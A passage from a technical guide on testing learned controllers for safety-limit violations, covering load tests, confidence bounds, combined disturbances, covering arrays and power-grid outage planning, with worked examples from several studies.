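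Pairing the scenarios makes differences between load levels easier to detect. The tester draws a set of starting states and random disturbances once, then reuses it at every level and for every controller. Suppose that 8 of 100 episodes contain a violation at normal load and 16 do at high load. If load had no effect and each level used separate random episodes, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Now suppose the same 100 scenarios ran at both levels, and the 16 violations consist of the original 8 plus 8 new ones. If load had no effect, the chance that all eight changes would go in the same direction is $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or 0.8%.

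The stress test in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning* has 50 runs for each type of load information, but these come from running five trained controllers on the same ten load histories. Because there are only ten distinct histories, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of load histories that cause a failure would be 26% even if none of the 50 runs failed.

Testers should write down the load levels, the number of episodes and the pass criteria before the first run. For the store, the criterion might be no violations in 59 episodes at each of 80%, 100% and 120% load, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5% at each level. Testers would report results above 120% without scoring them. If the controller must pass at all three levels, they need no Bonferroni correction, because a controller with a violation rate of 5% or more at any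 level has at most a 5% chance of passing there. They do need the correction if they plan to certify whichever levels pass.

### The PowerZooJax transmission experiment

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers on a simulated transmission network with 118 connection points, 186 lines and 54 generators. Each episode covers one day in 48 half-hour steps, with demand, wind and solar power taken from British records. At each step, the controller decides which generators to run and indicates how much each should produce. An optimiser then searches for the cheapest outputs that stay within the line and generator limits.

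There are two safety limits. No line may carry more than its rating (a breach is a thermal overload), and the running generators must have spare capacity of at least 5% of demand (a breach is a reserve shortfall). Pan and colleagues trained five controllers with PPO alone and five with PPO-Lagrangian, which used adaptive penalties with a cost budget of zero. They compared these controllers with two simple rules. "Merit order" switches on the cheapest generators until there is enough capacity and ignores the lines, while "all on" keeps all 54 generators running.

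Every method was tested in three settings: normal conditions, demand multiplied by 1.15, and line ratings cut to 85%. The table gives the percentage of steps with each type of violation.

| Method | Condition | Thermal overload | Reserve shortfall | Cost per day (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | normal | 35.5 | 7.3 | 1.58 |
| | load × 1.15 | 41.2 | 8.9 | 1.82 |
| | ratings × 0.85 | 49.3 | 5.5 | 1.57 |
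| Merit order | normal | 12.4 | 1.0 | 2.89 |
| | load × 1.15 | 16.8 | 1.8 | 3.31 |
| | ratings × 0.85 | 33.7 | 1.0 | 2.89 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | normal | 5.9 | 0 | 3.50 |
| | load × 1.15 | 8.9 | 0 | 3.78 |
| | ratings × 0.85 | 15.6 | 0 | 3.50 |
| All on | normal | 3.5 | 0 | 4.34 |
| | load × 1.15 | 7.5 | 0 | 4.68 |
| | ratings × 0.85 | 5.0 | 0 | 4.34 |

The benchmark requires that neither limit be violated at any step, and every method failed this criterion in all three conditions. The penalty did eliminate reserve shortfalls and cut overloads to about a sixth of PPO's rate under normal conditions, but at more than twice the cost.

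Cutting the line ratings hurt the penalty-trained controllers more than raising demand did. Their daily cost stayed at £3.50 million after the cut, which suggests that they ran much the same generators even though the lines could carry less. Higher demand changed their behaviour because meeting it required more generation.

The zero in the reserve column is a count, so the bound from the previous section applies to it. Each controller ran for 50 days in each condition, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the share of days with a reserve shortfall. Pooling the five controllers gives 250 days without a shortfall and an apparent bound of 1.2%. But the normal test days all come from January to March 2026, which has only 90 days, so the 250 must include repeats. Even if all 90 days appeared and were independent, the bound would be 3.3%, and it would apply only to winter.

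No such bound is possible for the overloads, because Pan and colleagues report them as a share of half-hour steps, not of days. A rate of 5.9% averages just under three steps a day. The experiment tested only one load level above normal, 115%, so it cannot show where between 100% and 115% the extra overloads begin, or what happens at higher loads.

### Violations that no controller could avoid

Under the higher demand, the network overloaded its lines in 7.5% of steps even with every generator running. A learned controller's rate of 8.9% therefore looks better than it did at first, since some of its overloads may have been impossible to prevent. A violation count does not distinguish a controller's mistakes from violations that no controller could prevent.

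Comparison with the all-on rule shows that some of the learned controllers' overloads were avoidable. The methods ran on matched days, so a learned controller's violation was avoidable if the rule kept the limits at the same step. With reduced ratings, the learned controllers overloaded lines in 15.6% of steps and the rule in 5.0%. Even if the learned controllers also overloaded lines at every step where the rule did, at least 10.6% of steps, or about two thirds of the controllers' overloads, were avoidable. Under higher demand, the same subtraction gives a minimum of only 1.4% of steps, or about 15% of the overloads, and the other 85% may or may not have been avoidable.

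The all-on rule cannot prove that an overload was unavoidable. Generators usually have a minimum output, so keeping all of them on can overload a line that would have stayed within its limit with one of them off. Some small overloads may also be numerical errors, since the optimiser stops after 200 iterations even if it has not fully converged.

A reference solver can test whether any controller could have passed a scenario. It receives the same scenario as the controller, including all future demand, and searches for a sequence of actions that keeps every limit. If it finds one, the scenario was passable. If it proves that none exists, no controller could have passed. If it runs out of time, the scenario remains undecided. Ramanujam and colleagues used the commercial optimiser Gurobi this way to solve their deterministic planning problems to the global optimum with all constraints enforced.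 They used the solutions mainly to judge how much reward the learned controllers had missed, but the same calculation shows which scenarios are passable.

The solver has an advantage because it has information about future events. In one of Ramanujam and colleagues' problems, machines break down at random, and the solver could plan around breakdowns that a controller could detect only when they happened. If such a solver fails a scenario, no controller can pass it, but a scenario that the solver passes may still be too hard for any controller without foresight. To narrow this gap, a tester can add a reference controller that uses only current conditions. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning* includes a simple rule-based controller that receives the true load, and this controller kept the grid running for all 3,000 steps in each of five scenarios. A controller given the true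 current load could therefore survive those scenarios without foresight.

Unavoidable violations should still be counted, because a line overheats whether or not anyone could have prevented it. The remedy for them is stronger equipment or a smaller operating domain, as with the store's two blocked outlets, while avoidable violations point to a problem with the controller's training or design.

### What to record at each level

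Let $m_t$ be the safety margin at step $t$, which is negative when the monitored quantity is past its limit. Six measures describe an episode well enough to compare load levels:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Any violation | whether $m_t < 0$ at one or more steps |
| Share of steps | percentage of steps with $m_t < 0$ |
| Worst excess | the largest value of $-m_t$, if positive |
| Duration | the longest unbroken run of steps with $m_t < 0$ |
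| Smallest margin | the lowest value of $m_t$, including in clean episodes |
| Recovery time | steps from the end of the disturbance until the quantity is inside its limit and stays there |

The most important measure depends on how the equipment fails. The worst excess matters most for a part that can be crushed, while duration matters more for an overhead line, which takes time to heat up. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed with grid operators, notes that prolonged overloads can cause permanent damage. The measures can diverge widely. In the transmission experiment under normal conditions, PPO overloaded lines six times as often as PPO-Lagrangian, but its total excess was 140 times as large (248 MW a day, added up over lines and steps, against 1.8). The excess per overloaded step was about 14.5 MW for PPO and 0.6 MW for PPO-Lagrangian.

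With many monitored quantities, the smallest margin should be taken across all of them, with each margin expressed as a share of its own limit. Adding the margins can hide a violation. The reward in *RL2Grid* sums the spare capacity of all the lines, which is reasonable for training, but on a network of 186 lines the sum can stay well above zero while one line is overloaded.

Episodes that end early distort duration and recovery time. If the quantity is still past its limit when the episode ends, the tester should record the episode as not recovered, because leaving it out would remove the worst cases from the average. Marchesini and colleagues use a related measure, the survival rate, defined as the share of an episode's steps that the grid completes before it collapses. This measure suits their month-long episodes, but a grid can survive the whole month despite many overloads.

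A gradual rise in violations can also make a controller look safer than it is. *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026) tested a charging controller at low, medium and high demand. The transformer was already overloaded by 89 kWh at low demand, and the overload rose to 181 kWh at high demand. This was 27% of the energy charged at low demand and 29% at high demand, so the heavier load mostly scaled up an existing violation. The paper nevertheless cites the gradual change as support for the controller's robustness.

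### Shrinking margins and thresholds

The smallest margin is useful because it changes before violations appear. In another experiment by Pan and colleagues, twelve devices, including batteries and solar inverters, helped keep the voltage on a local network between 0.94 and 1.06 times its nominal value. At normal load, no violations occurred even when the devices were idle, so the violation count could not separate good controllers from bad ones.

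Pan and colleagues then narrowed the band to between 0.96 and 1.04. The devices behaved exactly as before and the voltage never went above 1.00, so a violation now means that the voltage was less than 0.02 above its original lower limit. The figures below are violations per day, out of 48 steps.

| Method | Violations at normal load | Margin below 0.02 at normal load | Violations under load stress |
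|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, fixed penalty | 0 | 4.91 | 0.23 |
| Local voltage rule | 0 | 5.97 | 0.33 |
| Learned, adaptive penalty | 0.007 | 7.94 | 0.83 |
| Devices idle | 0 | 8.73 | 0.93 |

Ranking the four methods by their margins at normal load gives the same order as ranking them by their violations under load stress. A tester could have predicted from the margins that the adaptive penalty would do worse than a simple rule. This is modest evidence because there are only four methods, but the simulator already calculates the margins, so they take no extra work to obtain.

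It is tempting to go further and extend the margin curve to find the load at which it reaches zero. This fails when something in the system runs out before the margin does. Suppose the store's controller applies a correction equal to a quarter of the distance between the level and 5, up to its maximum of 1.0. With one outlet blocked, the level settles where the correction equals the push:

| Load level | Correction in use | Level settles at | Smallest margin |
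|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 110% | 0.7 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 120% | 0.8 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 130% | 0.9 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 140% | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 150% | 1.0 | does not settle | passes 10 on step 19 |

The level never settles at any load above 140%, because the controller has no correction left. The margin is a poor guide to this limit. It shrinks by exactly 0.4 for every 10 points of load up to 140%, and a straight line through those five results reaches zero at 165%. The unused correction, shown in the second column, is a better guide. It falls from 0.4 to zero, and a straight line through it reaches zero at 140%. Testers should therefore track how close each actuator is to its maximum as well as how close the monitored quantity is to its limit. On a grid, this means tracking the generators' spare output and the charge left in the batteries.

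### A robot insertion test with a stress subset fixed in advance

*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) applies several of these practices to a simulated robot arm that pushes a peg 30 mm into a tilted hole. The force along the peg must stay below a limit that varies from task to task. Greater friction makes the peg harder to push and corresponds to higher demand on a grid, while a lower force limit corresponds to a lower line rating. The controller receives the force limit but not the friction.

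He and Deng set the test range before comparing any learned controllers. They ran simple controllers with fixed gains (the gain sets how stiffly the arm corrects its position) for 21 insertions at each of three gains, and used the peak forces to choose force limits between 6.5 N and 9 N. They also defined a stress subset in advance, the conditions with a force limit of 7.5 N or less and a static friction coefficient of 0.85 or more. The main test had 36 combinations of force limit, gain range and friction, so anyone choosing a subset afterwards could probably have found one that favoured almost any method.

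Each of the five methods ran 32 episodes per combination for each of five training seeds. The fixed controller used five matched batches instead of seeds. The total was 28,800 episodes. Every method started from the same positions and contact conditions. An episode counted as a success only if the peg went all the way in, the gain stayed in its permitted range and the force stayed within its limit at every simulation step (120 per second).

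| Method | Success, all conditions | Success, stress subset | Peg inserted, regardless of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed controller | 85.8% | 72.3% | 96.5% |
| Same, without the force limit as input | 82.4% | 66.6% | 95.1% |
| Same task, different force penalty | 73.6% | 51.3% | 93.8% |
| Receives the gain range, not the force limit | 89.3% | 80.5% | 95.3% |
| Fixed gain | 50.1% | 19.3% | 69.7% |

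Judged by the last column alone, the four learned methods look almost equally good. Their scores differ more on the stress subset, but He and Deng found no statistically significant difference between the proposed controller and the other learned methods. They treated the five training seeds as the units of comparison, and results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the proposed controller's stress score. The proposed controller's 53-point advantage over the fixed controller was significant on a paired t-test. With five pairs, an exact test that uses only the direction of each difference cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06.

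The highest score went to a controller that did not receive the force limit as input. He and Deng attribute this to its uniform caution, which works well on average but cannot adapt to a stricter task. In a separate sweep at a friction of 0.85, they lowered the limit to 6.5 N. The proposed controller succeeded in 36.9% of episodes, compared with 3.1% for the version without the limit as input. Changing only the limit therefore tests different things depending on whether the controller receives it. A controller that does not receive the limit behaves the same way when it changes, so the test measures the margins of that behaviour, as in the voltage experiment.

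Success dropped sharply when either friction or the force limit moved outside the training range. It stayed above 72% at every friction value up to 1.10, then fell to 14.9% at 1.25. Success became unreliable at force limits below about 6.25 N and was zero at 5.5 N, even though the robot still inserted the peg in most episodes. Results from within the training range alone would not have shown where either drop occurs.

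He and Deng also combined their harshest changes in friction, contact stiffness, fixture position and sensor noise. All five methods scored zero, including those that had succeeded in over 80% of episodes with only the fixture or the sensors disturbed. Without a reference solver, we can't tell whether any controller could have completed that task within the force limit.

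## Experiments with several disruptions at once

A controller that keeps its limits under each disruption alone may still break them when two happen together. One reason is that disruptions can draw on the same reserve, as a 150% load and a blocked outlet did in the store. On a grid, the remaining generators have to make up for both a failed power station and a drop in the wind, and their spare capacity may be enough for either one but not for both.

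A controller may be able to correct a problem but fail to do so because a faulty sensor hides it. For example, suppose a controller slows a motor when the temperature sensor gives a hot reading. If the cooling fan fails, the controller slows the motor and the temperature stays within its limit. If the sensor freezes at a cool reading while the fan still works, the motor never gets hot, so the frozen reading does no harm. If both faults occur together, the motor runs at full speed without cooling and overheats. Any controller would pass a test of the frozen sensor alone, because that test doesn't require an accurate reading.

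The order of the faults matters too. If the fan fails first, the controller has already slowed the motor when the sensor freezes, and the frozen reading is hot enough to keep the speed down. The gap between disruptions matters when a reserve takes time to refill. A battery that can cover a one-hour outage and needs three hours to recharge will cover two one-hour outages four hours apart. If the gap is one hour, the battery is a third full when the second outage begins and runs out after 20 minutes.

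### Six disturbances on matched starting states

*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) measures how often results for single disturbances hold for their combination. It tests six robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The tasks come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household jobs such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. An episode succeeds if the arm reaches the goal in time, so the study measures task failures rather than constraint violations, but the problem of combining disturbances is the same.

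Sawada and Kasahara used six disturbances. They moved the camera, changed the lighting, shifted the arm's starting position, corrupted the image, distorted the arm's movements and reworded the instruction. At each of three severity levels, they used a fixed set of 400 cases (40 tasks with ten starting states each) and assigned every case one setting of each disturbance. Each policy ran each case seven times, once with each disturbance alone and once with all six together at the same settings.

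Because the cases match, it is possible to count changes in both directions. An emergent failure is a case that succeeds under each disturbance alone and fails when all six act together. A compensated success is a case that fails under at least one disturbance alone but succeeds under all six. Write $R_e$ and $R_c$ for the shares of cases with each kind of change, $S_{\text{conj}}$ for the share that succeeds in all six single tests and $S_{\text{sim}}$ for the share that succeeds in the combined test. Then

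$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}} = R_c - R_e ,$$

so the two kinds of change can cancel. The table gives five of the 18 combinations of policy and severity, as percentages of cases.

| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | All changes | Net effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.50 | 13.75 | 27.25 | +0.25 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.50 | 12.50 | 29.00 | −4.00 |
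| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75 | 8.75 | 18.50 | −1.00 |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75 | 11.75 | 34.50 | −11.00 |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25 | 13.25 | 33.50 | −7.00 |

Comparing success rates would have shown no effect for OpenVLA-OFT, although more than a quarter of the cases changed outcome. The net effect was statistically distinguishable from zero in ten of the 18 combinations, including those in the last two rows of the table.

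The mild results for VLA-JEPA show how much the single tests are worth. The reported rates correspond to these numbers of cases:

| | Succeeds with all six | Fails with all six |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds under each alone | 313 | 39 |
| Fails under at least one alone | 35 | 13 |

Of the 52 failures in the combined test, 39 came from cases that had passed every single-disruption test. These cases failed less often (39 of 352, or 11%) than those that had not passed them all (13 of 48, or 27%), but an assessor who relied on the single-disruption tests would have missed three quarters of the failures.

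Some of these changes could be due to chance, because three of the six policies choose their movements partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara reran all the disturbed episodes for those three. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 percentage points and that of compensated successes by at most 2.75, which they take as evidence against chance. This is a weak check, because a policy that failed purely at random would also produce similar rates in both runs. If a policy succeeded 97% of the time in every condition, it would pass all six single tests in 83% of cases, so chance alone would make 16% of cases compensated successes and 2.5% emergent failures. A better check would be to run the same condition twice and count the cases whose outcome changes.

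This kind of randomness can't explain the whole result, however. It produces mostly compensated successes, while VLA-JEPA and π0.5 had more emergent failures. More than a quarter of cases also changed for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which don't make random choices.

A controller can pass a combined test because one disturbance offsets another. A rise in demand, for example, lowers a voltage that surplus solar power has pushed too high. The controller can therefore pass a test with every disruption at full strength but fail when the disruptions are fewer or weaker.

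Sawada and Kasahara acknowledge that their combined test doesn't identify which disturbances cause a failure. Six disturbances can be combined in 57 ways, and they tested only the combination of all six. Sometimes a single disturbance is enough to cause the failure. The policy PredVLA succeeded in at most 1.2% of cases under all six disturbances, but it also failed nearly everywhere when only the instruction was reworded.

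### A five-part stress test of an aircraft throttle

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested a learned controller that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 to hold a commanded airspeed. They simplified the aircraft so that only its airspeed and engine power change. They ran the controller alone and with each of two safety filters. One filter limits how quickly the throttle can move. The other predicts the airspeed, adds an allowance for prediction error and chooses a throttle setting that keeps the worst predicted case within the requirement where possible.

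The hardest scenario combines five stresses: a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, a limit on how fast the throttle can change, noisy measurements with delayed actions, and a jump in the commanded speed during the episode. An episode passes if the airspeed error stays within a set band for the last few seconds. The figures are percentages of 20 episodes.

| Scenario | Permitted error | Controller alone | With rate limit | With predictive filter |
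|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stress | 5% for 10 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild | 4% for 8 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate | 3% for 6 s | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| All five stresses | 2% for 5 s | 60 | 75 | 95 |

Beirami and Islam narrowed the permitted error band as they added stresses, so the table reflects both changes. They also report the average margin to the requirement, so the two effects can be roughly separated. For the controller alone, the worst error averaged 0.6% without stress, 1.4% under moderate stress and 1.4% under all five stresses. The drop in its pass rate from 90% to 60% may therefore be due more to the narrower band than to the extra stresses.

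These margins need some caution because one of them conflicts with its pass rate. Under all five stresses, no episode can have a margin above 0.02. If a quarter of the episodes with the rate limit failed, the average margin across all episodes with the limit can't exceed 0.015, but the reported average is 0.017.

Twenty episodes are also too few for a strong claim. Even the best method failed once in 20, which gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on its failure rate. The gap between 60% and 95% is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test), but the gap between the two filters could be (p ≈ 0.18).

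A tester could learn more from the same combination of five stresses by keeping the requirement fixed and removing one stress at a time. This takes five more conditions, while testing every other subset of two or more stresses would take 25. If the pass rate recovers without the delay, the delay contributes to the failures. The method misses cases where either of two stresses is enough to cause the failure, because removing one leaves the other in place.

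### Nine tests for every pair

A covering array is a small set of tests in which, for any $t$ factors, every combination of their values appears at least once. If load, outage, sensor condition and the delay before an action takes effect can each take three values, there are $3^4 = 81$ full combinations, but nine tests are enough to cover every pair of values from different factors.

| Test | Load | Outage | Sensor | Delay |
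|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none | correct | none |
| 2 | 100% | line | noisy | three steps |
| 3 | 100% | generator | frozen | one step |
| 4 | 120% | none | noisy | one step |
| 5 | 120% | line | frozen | none |
| 6 | 120% | generator | correct | three steps |
| 7 | 140% | none | frozen | three steps |
| 8 | 140% | line | correct | one step |
| 9 | 140% | generator | noisy | none |

There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has nine pairs of values, which makes 54 pairs. Each test contains six pairs, so nine tests cover all 54 if no pair repeats. A pair would repeat only if two tests had the same values for two factors, and any two tests in the table share just one value. For example, tests 1 and 2 share only the load, and tests 1 and 8 share only the correct sensor. The nine tests therefore cover every pair exactly once.

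The nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples. They omit a generator outage with a frozen sensor at 140% load, which could easily be the most dangerous triple. Covering every triple takes 27 tests. The tester numbers the levels of each factor 0, 1 and 2, and runs all 27 combinations of load, outage and sensor. In each test, the delay's level is the remainder when the sum of the other three numbers is divided by 3. Any three levels then determine the fourth, so every triple appears exactly once.

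The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the number of tests needed to cover every $t$-way combination is roughly proportional to $v^t \log n$ for $n$ factors with $v$ levels each. Adding levels therefore increases the number of tests much more than adding factors does. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) used 47 tests, out of about 31 billion full combinations, to cover all 2,562 pairs in a simulated driving scenario with 16 factors.

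Some combinations are impossible, and the array has to leave them out but still cover the valid pairs that shared a row with them. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a constraint rules out two of 36 configurations, and nine tests still cover every valid pair.

Ordinary software usually gives the same result each time it runs on the same input, but an episode with a learned controller also depends on noise and the starting state. One clean episode per row is therefore weak evidence. Cody, Lanus and colleagues make the same point about machine learning in general in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022).

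To show with 95% confidence that a row's violation rate is below 5%, testers need 59 episodes without a violation, or 1,593 for all 27 rows. If they plan to certify whichever rows pass, they need the Bonferroni correction. Reaching 95% joint confidence then takes 123 episodes without a violation per row, or 3,321 in total.

If no violations are allowed, a good controller will often fail the test. A controller with a true violation rate of 0.1% in every row has only a 20% chance of completing all 1,593 episodes without a violation. If the testers instead run 93 episodes per row, 2,511 in total, and allow up to one violation per row, the statistical standard stays the same and this controller's chance of passing rises to about 90%.

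### Software failures and learned controllers

Covering pairs and triples makes sense if most failures need only a few factors. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST studies of software from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two factors triggered most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. For example, a program might fail only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. The original data contained no failures that needed more than six factors, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports none since. According to Qin and colleagues' summary of the published figures, covering pairs can detect more than 70% of faults, covering triples about 90%, and covering six-way combinations nearly all. NIST calls tests of all four- to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they don't guarantee finding every defect.

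This pattern in software plausibly arises because programs branch on conditions, and programmers seldom write a condition with many variables. Exceeding a physical limit can take many factors, because small effects can add up. If eight disturbances each use 13% of a controller's reserve, any seven use 91% and all eight use 104%, so the failure needs all eight. One test with all eight will find this failure if the effects only add, but it may pass if some effects offset others.

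Continuous inputs are also difficult for covering arrays, which need a few fixed values for each factor. Tests at 120% and 140% load will miss a failure that occurs only between 126% and 134%. A single factor can stand for many quantities. Sawada and Kasahara's five measurable disturbances have more than 20 continuous parameters between them, including five for the camera. Tuncali and colleagues started with the tests in their array that came closest to the boundary between colliding and not colliding, then searched over the continuous values around them.

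Timing adds the most combinations. A row that pairs a line outage with a frozen sensor does not specify when either begins, and in an episode of 1,500 steps the two starting times can combine in 2.25 million ways. The controller's earlier actions also matter because they determine how much charge is left in a battery, or how close a line is to its temperature limit, when a fault begins.

Cody and colleagues provide some evidence that pairs of factor values are still informative for learned systems. They trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits, tested it on rotated ones and described each image by four simple factors. At a rotation of 45°, accuracy was 49% on images whose pairs of values had all occurred in the training data, and 18% on images with at least one new pair. But in early experiments without the one factor that changed with rotation, accuracy was unrelated to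 whether the training data contained an image's pairs. A classifier is also much simpler to test than a controller, whose actions affect its later inputs.

The six-factor limit therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a learned controller is safe. NIST's counts come from a different kind of system, and Sawada and Kasahara can't provide equivalent counts for robot policies because they tested disturbances only one at a time and six at a time. Covering arrays are still an efficient way to find failures that involve two or three factors.

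### Common causes and consequences

Testers can seldom run every combination, so they need to decide which ones matter most. Probability is one criterion, and it depends heavily on whether the disruptions share a cause. Three independent disruptions that each occur in 1% of episodes coincide in

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001 ,$$

or one episode in a million. Now add a storm that occurs in one episode in a thousand and gives each disruption a 50% chance. The storm alone produces all three in

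$$0.001 \times 0.5^3 = 0.000125 ,$$

which is 125 times as often. Adding the episodes without a storm gives these totals:

| Disruptions present | Independent | With the storm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in particular | 1% | 1.05% | 5% |
| Two in particular | 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 3.5 times |
| All three | 1 in a million | 126 in a million | 126 times |

The rate of any single disruption hardly changes, so an operator who records each one separately would probably not notice the common cause. Records of which disruptions occurred together are much more useful, and they also improve the test. In this example, 99% of the episodes with all three disruptions take place during a storm, so the test should include a storm's other effects, such as changes in demand.

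The other criterion is how serious a violation would be. Suppose a violation under two disruptions costs £10,000, while one under all three causes a blackout costing £10 million. Before testing, the prudent assumption is that the controller fails whenever either combination occurs. The expected loss per episode is then £1 for the pair and £10 for the triple if the disruptions are independent, and £3.50 and £1,260 with the storm. If 59 episodes without a violation then bound the violation rate under all three disruptions at 5%, the expected loss from the triple with the storm falls to at most £63.

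These figures are accurate enough to rank combinations, but usually too rough for much else. The least reliable is often a tiny probability calculated by multiplying the rates of the individual disruptions, which assumes they are independent. A severe combination should stay on the list unless there is evidence that its disruptions are independent.

### Outage combinations in grid planning

Grid planners have long dealt with the same problem. In North America they follow *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001), a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The current version has been enforceable since July 2023, according to Texas RE (2024), the regional body that monitors compliance in Texas. The standard groups outages as follows. The last column shows whether planners may cut off customers whom the fault did not disconnect.

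| Event | Category | May cut off other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one generator, circuit or transformer | P1 | generally no |
| Loss of a generator, time to adjust, then a second loss | P3 | generally no |
| Fault plus a stuck breaker or failed protection device | P4, P5 | mostly at lower voltages only |
| Loss of a circuit or transformer, time to adjust, then another | P6 | yes |
| Loss of two circuits on the same towers | P7 | yes |
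| Two losses with no time to adjust, or loss of a whole power station | extreme | no fixed limit |

In every category from P1 to P7, equipment must stay within its ratings and the outage must not spread uncontrollably. If a plan fails this test, planners have to correct it. For extreme events, they only have to study the effects and, if outages would cascade, consider ways to make the cascade less likely or less severe.

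Several features of the standard would suit learned controllers. It classifies events partly by timing. The loss of two circuits falls in category P6 if operators can adjust the system between the two losses, and counts as an extreme event if they can't. The standard also lists causes that can disable several components at once, including shared towers, a failed gas pipeline, wildfire, severe weather and a cyberattack. Planners study both peak and off-peak load. They simulate only the combinations they expect to be most severe, and record their reasons for choosing them. That choice depends on expert judgement, which may be less reliable for a new controller whose weaknesses nobody has seen yet.

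TPL-001 did not adequately cover extreme heat and cold. Kang (2025), in *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, describes a newer standard for these conditions. Extreme temperatures can raise demand and disable equipment at the same time, so a planner who varies load and outages separately may underestimate their effect.

Research on blackouts suggests where to look for dangerous combinations. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) simulated the US and southern Canadian grid under 46 conditions from 2008 to 2013. In each simulation they removed three lines at random, then let overheated lines drop out one at a time while the power rerouted. Under any one condition, well below 1% of lines were vulnerable, meaning they failed from overload in more than about one simulation in 2,000. In Texas, an average of 48 of the 7,637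 lines were vulnerable.

Large blackouts were more likely when the three initial outages were close to one another and to a vulnerable line. The Texas grid has about 74 billion possible sets of three outages, so choosing them at random would waste most of the tests. But the vulnerable lines changed with the condition of the grid, so the same three outages could be harmless on one day and cause a large cascade on another. Testers therefore have to identify the vulnerable lines again at each load level. They should do this with the learned controller running, because its actions change the power flows and the simulations did not include one.

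Lines can fail together even without an outside cause such as a storm. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017) found that failures are correlated within groups of lines, some of them surprisingly large. Testers can treat these groups like equipment that shares a tower.

In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) tested a learned controller on a 20-line grid, which is small enough to try every set of one to five initial line outages (21,699 sets). They raised the load by 25% and added a simulated opponent that kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. The controller's average survival score was about 99 for sets of two to five outages, compared with 37 for two outages and 1 for five when no controller acted.

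The controller's lowest score, 95.1, was for single outages. There are only 20 of these, so one line whose loss ended the episode almost at once would explain the lower score. An average over thousands of larger sets could hide a similar weakness. A controller can also survive an episode while some lines are overloaded. Testing every combination of outages soon becomes impractical. The 186-line network in Pan and colleagues' experiment has just over a million possible sets of three outages and 1.8 billion sets of five.

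### Choosing which combinations to test

The following procedure combines these methods. As in a load test, testers should write down their choices for steps 1 to 5 in advance.

1. **List the disruptions.** Give each one a few levels, including "absent", and mark the combinations that cannot occur. Note which disruptions draw on the same reserve and which ones affect the sensors needed to handle another.

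2. **Run each disruption alone.** Use the same starting states and random disturbances that the combined tests will use, so that emergent failures and compensated successes show up case by case.

3. **Cover all pairs across all factors.** Repeat each row often enough to bound its violation rate.

4. **Cover triples where they matter most.** With four or five factors, this can mean all of them. With more, restrict the triples to disruptions that share a reserve, involve a sensor or affect equipment near a vulnerable line. Add one test with every disruption at full strength, since small effects may add up.

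5. **Add common-cause groups.** For each storm, heatwave, software update or shared power supply, list everything it could disable and test those disruptions together, along with its effect on load. Include these groups whether or not the array already contains them, and give priority to those with the highest expected loss.

6. **Vary the timing of the worst combinations.** Take the combinations with the smallest safety margins and start the disruptions together, in each order, and with the second arriving while the system is still recovering from the first. Run the episodes long enough for a slow rise to reach its limit.

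7. **Locate the cause of each failure.** Remove one disruption at a time from the failed case and rerun it. Keep removing disruptions as long as the violation persists, until taking away any one of those left prevents it. A reference solver can then show whether any controller could have kept the limits.

For the four factors above, the procedure has 72 conditions to run after the single tests: 27 rows, five common-cause groups, and four timing variants of each of the ten worst combinations. At 59 clean episodes per condition, that is 4,248 episodes, fewer than the 5,000 that the lunar robot ran on a single type of terrain. The procedure deliberately tests rare combinations far more often than they occur in normal operation, so the share of these episodes with a violation does not estimate the violation rate in service.

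## Experiments outside the training conditions

Load tests and combination tests vary conditions that the tester chooses, but a controller in service also encounters other changes, such as a new site, an ageing pump or a run of hot summers. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use, and it limits how far an assessor can rely on earlier results.

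### Four kinds of shift

A shift can affect the controller's inputs, the way the system responds, how often disruptions occur, or the limits themselves. The store has an example of each:

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The level sensor reads 1 too low | A controller aiming for 5 holds the level at 6, so two blocked outlets bring it to the limit in 20 steps instead of 25 |
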